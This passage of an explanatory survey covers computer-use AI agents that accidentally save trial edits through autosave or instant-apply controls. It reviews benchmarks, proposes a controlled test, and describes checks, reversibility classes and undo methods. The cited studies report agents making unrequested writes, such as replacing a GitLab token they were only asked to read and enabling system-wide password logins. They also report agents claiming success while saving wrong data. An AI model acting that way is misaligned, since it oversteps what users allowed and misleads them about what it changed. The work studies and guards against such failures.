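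Abrich wrote the changes by hand after reading the checkers' code, so his counts show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make changes the checkers miss. Another 48 planned comparisons on WorkArena gave no usable result. He also runs a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions, so he has a stake in the problem.

### Few unrequested writes in ordinary business tasks

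*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) looked for unrequested writes in simpler tasks without deliberate traps. It compared agents that type commands in a terminal, agents that use a fixed set of tools, and agents that use a browser. The 729 tasks covered ServiceNow, GitLab (a software development platform) and ERPNext (a business management system).

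Their checkers tested only whether the requested change existed. To find other changes, they audited every request to change data in about 2,900 terminal runs and the same number of runs with fixed tools.

Some tasks only required finding information, so any write was unrequested. On these tasks, the terminal agents wrote something in 9 of 465 cases (1.9 percent) and the agents with fixed tools in 2 of 466 (0.4 percent). The clearest example was a GitLab task to read the access token for a news feed. Three of the four models tried to replace the token instead, which would normally stop the old one from working.

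The researchers also examined 200 tasks that asked for a single new record. Terminal agents created a duplicate in two of them, and the checker still scored one of the two as a success. The agents with fixed tools created no duplicates.

These rates are much lower than SABench's 15.2 percent, partly because SABench uses tasks designed to provoke mistakes. The audit also covered a narrower set of errors. An agent that updated the right record and then changed an unrelated one would not appear in either count.

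Bechard and colleagues left browser agents out of the audit because a click that submits a form looks the same in the trace as one that opens a menu. The audit therefore provides no rate for the agents most likely to encounter autosave and instant-apply controls.

### What happens when agents use the screen

In SABench, Agent-Diff, AppWorld and the terminal audit, agents change data by sending commands. An agent that calls a tool to close a ticket has little reason to think it is only looking around. These benchmarks therefore measure how often agents exceed their instructions or choose the wrong target, rather than how often they fail to realize that software has saved a change they were only trying out. WorkArena uses a browser, but agents have to explicitly submit the forms in Abrich's audit.

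The SABench researchers told three models to stop and ask before any write that outsiders could see or that affected something the user had not named. Unrequested writes fell by 52 to 71 percent, but the share of runs that met the goal also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. Like the confirmation rules described earlier, this instruction fails if the agent doesn't know that the page will save what it types.

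*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to those in which implicit commits occur. The agents used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard to carry out 28 tasks in Windows programs, including patient records and payroll software. Each run started on a fresh virtual machine, and the researchers compared the machine's files, databases and other monitored data before and after each run.

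They sorted the runs by whether the agent reported success and whether it left the data in an acceptable state. An agent that gave up without damaging anything counted as a safe failure. The results below are percentages of tasks, for instructions written by experts.

| Agent | Completed correctly | Failed safely | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1 | 85.7 | 7.1 |
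| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 35.7 |

GPT-5.4 had no unsafe outcomes, but it completed only one of the 28 tasks. In one unsafe run, an agent added a new patient to a dental practice's records and reported success, but it had saved the wrong insurance number.

Besides unwanted changes, the unsafe outcomes that Reintjes and colleagues counted include runs in which an agent reported success but gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong patient number. Eleven of the 28 tasks, including lookups and opening a program, weren't supposed to change any data, so some unsafe outcomes may have left the data intact. Each agent attempted each task only once per set of instructions, so a single run changes a rate by 3.6 percentage points.

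LegacyWorld does not separate changes that software saved automatically from those the agent saved itself. Because it compares only the beginning and end of a run, it could also miss a change that the agent tried and then undid.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, also studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. They reworded harmless tasks until the agents did something unsafe. In one case, the user wanted an account with limited access, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole system.

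Their definition covers only harm that an agent deliberately works toward, usually because it has misunderstood the user. It excludes plain mistakes, such as clicking Delete instead of Save. It would probably also exclude harm from an agent typing a trial value without knowing that the page will save it.

### A test that would isolate implicit commits

None of these studies isolates autosave or instant-apply controls, so they don't show how often agents make implicit commits by accident. The toggle benchmark described earlier measured needless clicks, but mostly on static screenshots, where a click doesn't change any saved state.

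A direct test could use two versions of the same program that differ only in how they save. One would keep edits pending until the agent pressed Save, and the other would save them automatically. The tasks would ask questions that an agent might answer by trying something, such as whether a budget can cover a higher rent. If $p_{\text{auto}}$ and $p_{\text{manual}}$ are the shares of runs with an unrequested write in each version, the effect of automatic saving is

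$$E = p_{\text{auto}} - p_{\text{manual}}$$

Some agents would save an unwanted change even if they had to press a button, so without the subtraction the test would mix implicit commits with the overreach that SABench already measures.

The program's database would need to log every write with its time and value. The log would show trial changes that the agent reversed, which a state diff misses, and researchers wouldn't have to guess from the trace which clicks saved something. It would also show how long each wrong value remained in the stored data. Researchers could have a simulated colleague open the file at random times to measure how often someone would have seen a wrong value. They could also compare the agent's final report with the log to see whether the agent disclosed its trial changes.

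Two variations would help explain the results. Changing the delay before each save would show whether agents ever undo a trial edit before it is saved. Adding a notice that the page saves automatically would show whether agents then make fewer trial edits.

Such a test would need far more runs than LegacyWorld's 28 for each agent and set of instructions. Suppose the true rates were 15 percent with automatic saving and 5 percent without. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about

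$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.15 \cdot 0.85 + 0.05 \cdot 0.95)}{(0.15 - 0.05)^2} \approx 137$$

independent runs of each version. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the test would also need a wide variety of tasks.

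## How an agent can detect a saved trial or work on a copy

Researchers running a test can read a program's database log to learn exactly when it stored a trial value. An agent working for a user rarely has such a log, so it has to judge from what the interface shows. The four kinds of interface differ in how much they show:

| Interface | When it saves | Visible sign | Who or what may receive the trial | What may remain after reversal |
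|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-apply settings | Usually at the click, though the effect may come later | The control moves; some programs add a "Saved" notice | The device or account, and anyone the setting affects | A missed alert, or related settings that the click cleared |
| Office files with AutoSave | Within seconds | An AutoSave switch in desktop programs | Colleagues, linked workbooks and automatic rules | An entry in Show Changes, or a figure someone copied |
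| Live documents and published pages | Almost at once for co-editors; up to several minutes for some public pages | Often only the text itself | Co-editors, email subscribers and public readers | History entries, emails and cached pages |
| Form fields | At a keystroke, at field exit or at Submit | Often none | The site and any trackers on it | Other companies' copies, and marketing emails |

An agent should ask the user before typing personal information into a form field, because form fields give the least warning that they are saving input and can retain the most data. For the other three kinds of interface, a few quick checks are often enough.

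### Checks before the first edit

The easiest check is to look for Save, Apply and Cancel buttons, which takes only the current screenshot. But both their presence and their absence can mislead. An Apply button may govern only some of a window's controls, as on the KDE page where the firmware checkbox took effect immediately. A page may also show no Save button until someone starts editing, as Salesforce does.

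The agent can also look for signs displayed before any edit, such as a notice that changes take effect immediately or an AutoSave switch that is on. A "Saved" label that was there before the edit is weaker evidence, because it may refer to the last manual save or to a draft that exists only in the browser.

Reading the help page takes longer, and the page may describe another version of the software. The two forum threads about emails from Confluence live docs gave opposite answers eight months apart. The agent should open the help page before it touches a field, because clicking a help link after typing takes the cursor out of the field and may save the trial. Switching to another browser tab can have the same effect.

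None of these checks changes the user's data. If they don't show whether the page saves by itself, the agent should assume that it does. An agent that wrongly assumes the page waits for Save changes real data, while the opposite mistake means taking some needless care and having to remember to press Save at the end.

### Checks after an edit

Other checks work only after the agent has edited something, so they can detect a save but can't prevent it. They are most useful on a harmless field, on a copy, or when the agent needs to know whether it has something to repair.

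A "Saved" message after an edit is good evidence that the edit was saved, but a missing message proves little, because some software omits it on purpose and an agent may miss one that does appear. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *Task-State Governance* that notifications lasting less than a second can slip between two screenshots. A general check for visible effects doesn't help much either. In one such check, from *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a model compares the screen before and after an action and judges whether the action had a visible effect. If an agent types a trial rent, the model will see a visible effect whether or not the program has saved the number.

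Reloading the page seems more decisive, but either result has several explanations:

| After the reload, the page shows | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The trial value | The server stored it before the reload; leaving the page triggered the save; or the browser restored a local draft that never reached the server |
| The old value | The page waits for a Save button; the reload interrupted a delayed save; or the save was still on its way |

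Suppose a page saves three seconds after the last keystroke, and the agent reloads it after one second. The old value may come back, and the agent may wrongly conclude that the page needs an explicit save. The next time it tries a value, it spends eight seconds reading the result, and the page saves the trial value.

Local drafts cause the opposite error, leading an agent to think the server has saved its text when it hasn't. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) typed drafts into test pages in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, closed them, and tried to get the text back. One page saved every change in the browser's own storage. Its text reappeared in full in all three browsers, even on a fresh visit, although no server had received anything. An ordinary text box with no saving was empty on a fresh visit, but restoring the closed tab brought its text back in Chromium and Firefox, though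 not in Safari. An agent that tests for a save by reopening a closed tab could therefore mistake a browser feature for a save.

An agent can usually tell whether a trial value was saved to the server by signing in from a separate browser profile. That profile has no access to the first one's local drafts, so a trial value that appears there must have come from the server. This takes another login, and a cached page may still show the old value for some minutes. To learn what a colleague can see, the agent would need an account with the colleague's permissions.

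Searching version history or an activity log takes the most work, but it is the only one of these checks that can show a trial after the agent has reversed it. An empty history doesn't prove that nothing happened, because Google may merge versions and Excel's Show Changes leaves out filters. Many settings pages have no history.

The agent also needs to confirm that its correction reached the server. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a comparison agent often declared a task finished before web updates had been saved. An agent that restores the old rent and closes the page too soon could leave the trial value in the stored file, even though its last screenshot shows the right value.

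### Working on a copy

An agent that works on a copy doesn't need to know when the software saves. For a workbook, Save a Copy is enough, and suggesting mode protects the wording of a document. A settings page usually can't be duplicated, so the agent would need a test account. For a whole computer, the agent can use a virtual machine and take a snapshot first.

Programs built for agents can let them test a plan before anything changes. *CLI-Anything* (2026) describes command-line versions of desktop programs that provide dry-run modes and keep a copy of the project for undo. A dry run is safer than trying a control on a live page, provided it predicts the real command correctly, but an agent that has only a screen and a mouse cannot use one.

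Unlike a snapshot, a screenshot cannot restore an app's earlier state. PrecogUI, a phone agent by Kang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), stores the last confirmed screenshot, its layout and the action taken, but the researchers point out that this record cannot restore the app. They distinguish three ways of going back: pressing buttons such as Back or Close, restarting the whole test task, and restoring a saved state where an emulator supports it. Only the last resembles a staging copy. On a page that saves when the agent leaves a field, pressing Back may itself commit the trial.

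A copy can leave out whatever made the trial risky. A duplicate budget lacks the costs that colleagues enter in the original after the agent copies it. A test account has no followers, so it can't show that a change would email 40 people, and it may lack options that only administrators see. Some effects also take time to appear, so a test on Tuesday won't show an email that goes out at the weekend.

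A copy can remain connected to the outside world. A duplicated spreadsheet may still contain a script that emails clients, and restoring a virtual machine's snapshot cannot unsend a message the machine has already sent. The agent should check for such connections before its first edit, and delete the copy afterward if it contains private data.

### Which option stops the weekend emails

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the option that stops work emails at weekends and turn it on. The notification page has no Save button. It has two vaguely labelled switches ("Smart delivery" and "Focus schedule"), a field for the delivery time, and a line that reads "Emails arrive every day".

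The agent finds no Cancel button either, so it treats every click as final. It reads the help page before changing anything but finds no explanation of whether either switch affects weekends. No test account is available. The agent therefore tells the user that the settings page saves immediately and asks once for permission to try the two switches. The next email is due the following morning, so a trial of a few seconds is unlikely to affect it. After the user agrees, the agent records every value on the settings page, including those it doesn't plan to change.

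| Step | Smart delivery | Focus schedule | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent records the page | Off | Off | 7:30 |
| It turns on Smart delivery; emails still arrive every day | On | Off | 9:00 |
| It turns Smart delivery off | Off | Off | 9:00 |
| It compares the page with its record and restores the time | Off | Off | 7:30 |
| It turns on Focus schedule; emails now arrive Monday to Friday | Off | On | 7:30 |

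Turning on Smart delivery also reset the delivery time, and turning it off did not restore the old time. An agent that had recorded only the two switches would have missed this, and the user's emails would have come an hour and a half late from then on.

The agent then opens the page in a second session to confirm that the server has the final values. A comparison of the stored settings before and after would show one change, but there were five: two clicks on Smart delivery, one on Focus schedule, and two changes to the delivery time, the first made by the page. The agent's report should list all five with their times and state that the page saved each one immediately. It should also state that, according to the summary line, no emails will be sent on weekends, but that this can't be confirmed until the next weekend.

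If the user had asked only which option stops the emails, the agent would have had less reason to click. It could have named the two candidates and explained that testing them would change live settings.

### When an agent should ask first

In the example, the agent asked because a click would change the user's data. Google's rule for auto browse uses the same test. An agent can apply this test only if it recognizes before acting that the action will change data.

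Tool developers can declare a tool's effects for the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, lets developers attach hints that a tool only reads data, may destroy data, or reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi argue that these hints don't cover how to undo an action or who could. They propose five classes instead. The examples below apply these classes to implicit commits and similar cases.

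| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Reading a help page |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded value that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify the user | An edit to a private file with a backup |
| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | A booking with a fixed cancellation fee |
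| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help or open-ended effort; also any change to access | Ask each time | A switch that controls who can edit |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without explicit authorization | Typing an email address that a tracker collects |

R1 requires that the old value is on record in full, that the agent already has the right to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the new value. A trial rent figure in a shared budget can meet the first two conditions but fail the third as soon as a colleague reads it.

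Other classifications are looser. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) counts setting and unsetting a flag as exactly reversible. Unsetting the flag restores its stored value, but doesn't recover an alert that failed to arrive while it was set. Yang and colleagues give an unsubmitted checkbox as an example of a reversible action, which is correct but doesn't cover a checkbox that takes effect when clicked.

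Even the strict classes are hard to apply consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change. Classifying a computer-use agent's actions is also difficult because all its clicks go through the same tool, and the class of each click depends on what is under the pointer.

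### Restoring a value without erasing newer work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing a change work. In one test, an agent edited a text file, and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a backup erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A more cautious program restored the backup only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it kept the later edit but left the agent's in place. A third program merged the versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping the other person's. When both edits were on the same line, the merging program also left the file unchanged.

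Their database test is a direct case of an implicit commit. The tool committed each update before it returned a result, so a ROLLBACK command afterward had nothing to cancel. The researchers instead used a reverse update with a condition. If $x_{\text{old}}$ is the recorded value, $x_{\text{trial}}$ the agent's value and $x_{\text{now}}$ the value at the moment of undoing, the result is

$$
x_{\text{after}} =
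\begin{cases}
x_{\text{old}}, & x_{\text{now}} = x_{\text{trial}} \\
x_{\text{now}}, & x_{\text{now}} \ne x_{\text{trial}}
\end{cases}
$$

In the shared sheet where a colleague replaced the trial rent of $4,400 with $4,200, this rule would have kept the $4,200. A database can also check and write in a single command, so nobody can change the value between the two steps, as they could when an agent rereads a cell before pressing undo. The rule would fail if the colleague had deliberately entered $4,400, because the condition would hold and the undo would erase a correct figure.

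Yang and colleagues built recovery into a system called TaskVM. For each task it keeps three sets of values: what the user wants, what must stay the same, and what the applications currently show. A task counts as complete only if fresh screenshots agree with the first two sets:

$$\text{valid} \iff (S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{desired}}) \land (S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{preserve}})$$

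The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". A separate model call does the checking without seeing the acting agent's reasoning. When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM previews which steps it can reverse and marks the effects it can't. It then reverses the rest by clicking and typing in the applications, or compensates for them, for example by sending a cancellation notice.

In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 applicable trials. Two ordinary agents running the same model had 3 and 5 applicable trials and restored the state in none of them, but they had no rollback command. Overall, TaskVM met every condition in 21 of 36 tasks, against 18 and 17 for the other two, a difference too small to establish much. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a screenshot shows only what an application displays, not what its server holds. Like a state diff, the check would miss a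 switch that an agent turned off and on again.

In a study with 37 people, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.6 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.6 with a chat interface. Eleven used rollback with TaskVM and two with the chat. Participants felt more in control with TaskVM, but their own interventions succeeded equally often with both, so the study doesn't show that they repaired more mistakes.

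Going back too far also wastes good work. When a user changes the instructions midway, Zhai and colleagues' method returns only to the point just before the earliest conflicting action. In tests with simulated tools, it produced results about as good as a full restart and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. However, its search for conflicts skips any action in the "exactly reversible" class. If the only conflict was a flipped setting, the published algorithm would not go back, and the agent's new plan would have to correct the setting.

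### How often agents manage to go back

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents can return to an earlier state by using the interface. They took successful runs from test environments, kept those that worked three times in a row when replayed, and had the model deliberately take a wrong step partway through. The agent had to continue from there.

The researchers did not want to rely on matching screenshots, because a hidden configuration file could differ behind identical ones. Suppose the agent should return to the state $d$ steps before the current state $s_t$, and let $f(s_t)$ be the state it reaches. In the ideal version of their test, the original next action $a_{t-d}$ must lead to the original next state:

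$$\mathcal{T}(f(s_t),\, a_{t-d}) = s_{t-d+1}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ gives the state an action produces. In practice, the researchers replayed all the remaining actions and checked whether the task still succeeded. They also required the recovered screen to match the original almost exactly.

The first two columns of results show how often agents returned to the earlier state within 2 or 10 steps without being told to. The last two show success on whole tasks with and without a recovery procedure. All figures are percentages from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

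| Agent | Went back, 2 steps | Went back, 10 steps | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 6.4 | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9 | 5.2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 5.3 | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 54.9 | 51.6 |

Without instructions, the rates were low partly because nobody had asked the agents to go back. With more steps, the stronger agents probably carried on with the task and moved further from the earlier state. An explicit instruction to recover raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Even with that instruction, EvoCUA returned to the earlier state in fewer than 5 percent of short OSWorld cases.

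The changes in task completion are small, and each comes from only two runs, but the two losses are still a useful warning. After an imperfect recovery, some agents acted as though they had reached the intended state. One tried to scroll through a font list that had closed. On a page that saves automatically, a failed attempt to repair a trial could add more unwanted changes.

Kang and colleagues report better results for PrecogUI, which attempted recovery in 12 to 19 percent of test runs and resumed successfully in about 70 to 73 percent of those. But they excluded purchases and messages that had been sent, and some recoveries used an emulator's saved states, which a user's own phone would not normally provide.

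None of these rates measures whether a trial had consequences. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that OSWorld and AndroidWorld score the final state, not whether an agent can reverse a side effect. Bang and colleagues' test also checks hidden state, but a recovery would still pass if the wrong step had emailed a coworker, as long as the email didn't affect the rest of the task.

### Whether the checking is worth the time

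TaskVM, which verifies everything, took 2.2 times as long as the simplest agent in the same tests, or about nine minutes per task instead of four. It made fewer model calls, so the delay came from longer or slower steps. Yang and colleagues could not separate the time spent checking from the time taken by the rest of the system.

Constant requests for confirmation are also tiresome. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs to count how often different rules would interrupt the user. Asking before every write would have caused 1,895 interruptions, and only 118 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one. Asking only before high-severity actions would have caused 1,087 interruptions and let 312 successful runs finish without one. But in a separate set of runs that contained attacks, this looser rule stopped only 9 of 29 harmful actions, while the stricter rule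 stopped 18. The agents in these runs used tools instead of operating a screen. In a self-saving spreadsheet, every cell edit is a write, so the stricter rule would probably interrupt more often.

The objection is therefore right about checking every action, but an agent doesn't have to do that. If a check takes $c$ seconds, the trial has probability $p$ of causing an unwanted change, the check would prevent it with probability $q$, and repairing the change would cost the equivalent of $L$ seconds, the check saves time on average when

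$$c < p\,q\,L$$

Suppose reading a help page takes 20 seconds, there is a 10 percent chance of an unwanted change, and the page would prevent half of such changes. If an unwanted change to a shared budget would take ten minutes to fix, the expected time saved is $0.1 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 600 = 30$ seconds, so the agent should read the page. For a font size that the agent can restore in five seconds, the expected time saved is only a quarter of a second, so it should try the change without reading the page.

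Checking also takes less effort as the agent continues to work on a page. Once it knows that the page saves by itself, it can assume the same of every similar control there, and it can ask the user once for the whole page, as in the weekend email example. Recording the old values takes almost no time when they are already in the screenshot. The agent can reserve slower checks, such as opening a second session or searching the history, for trials that other people might see.
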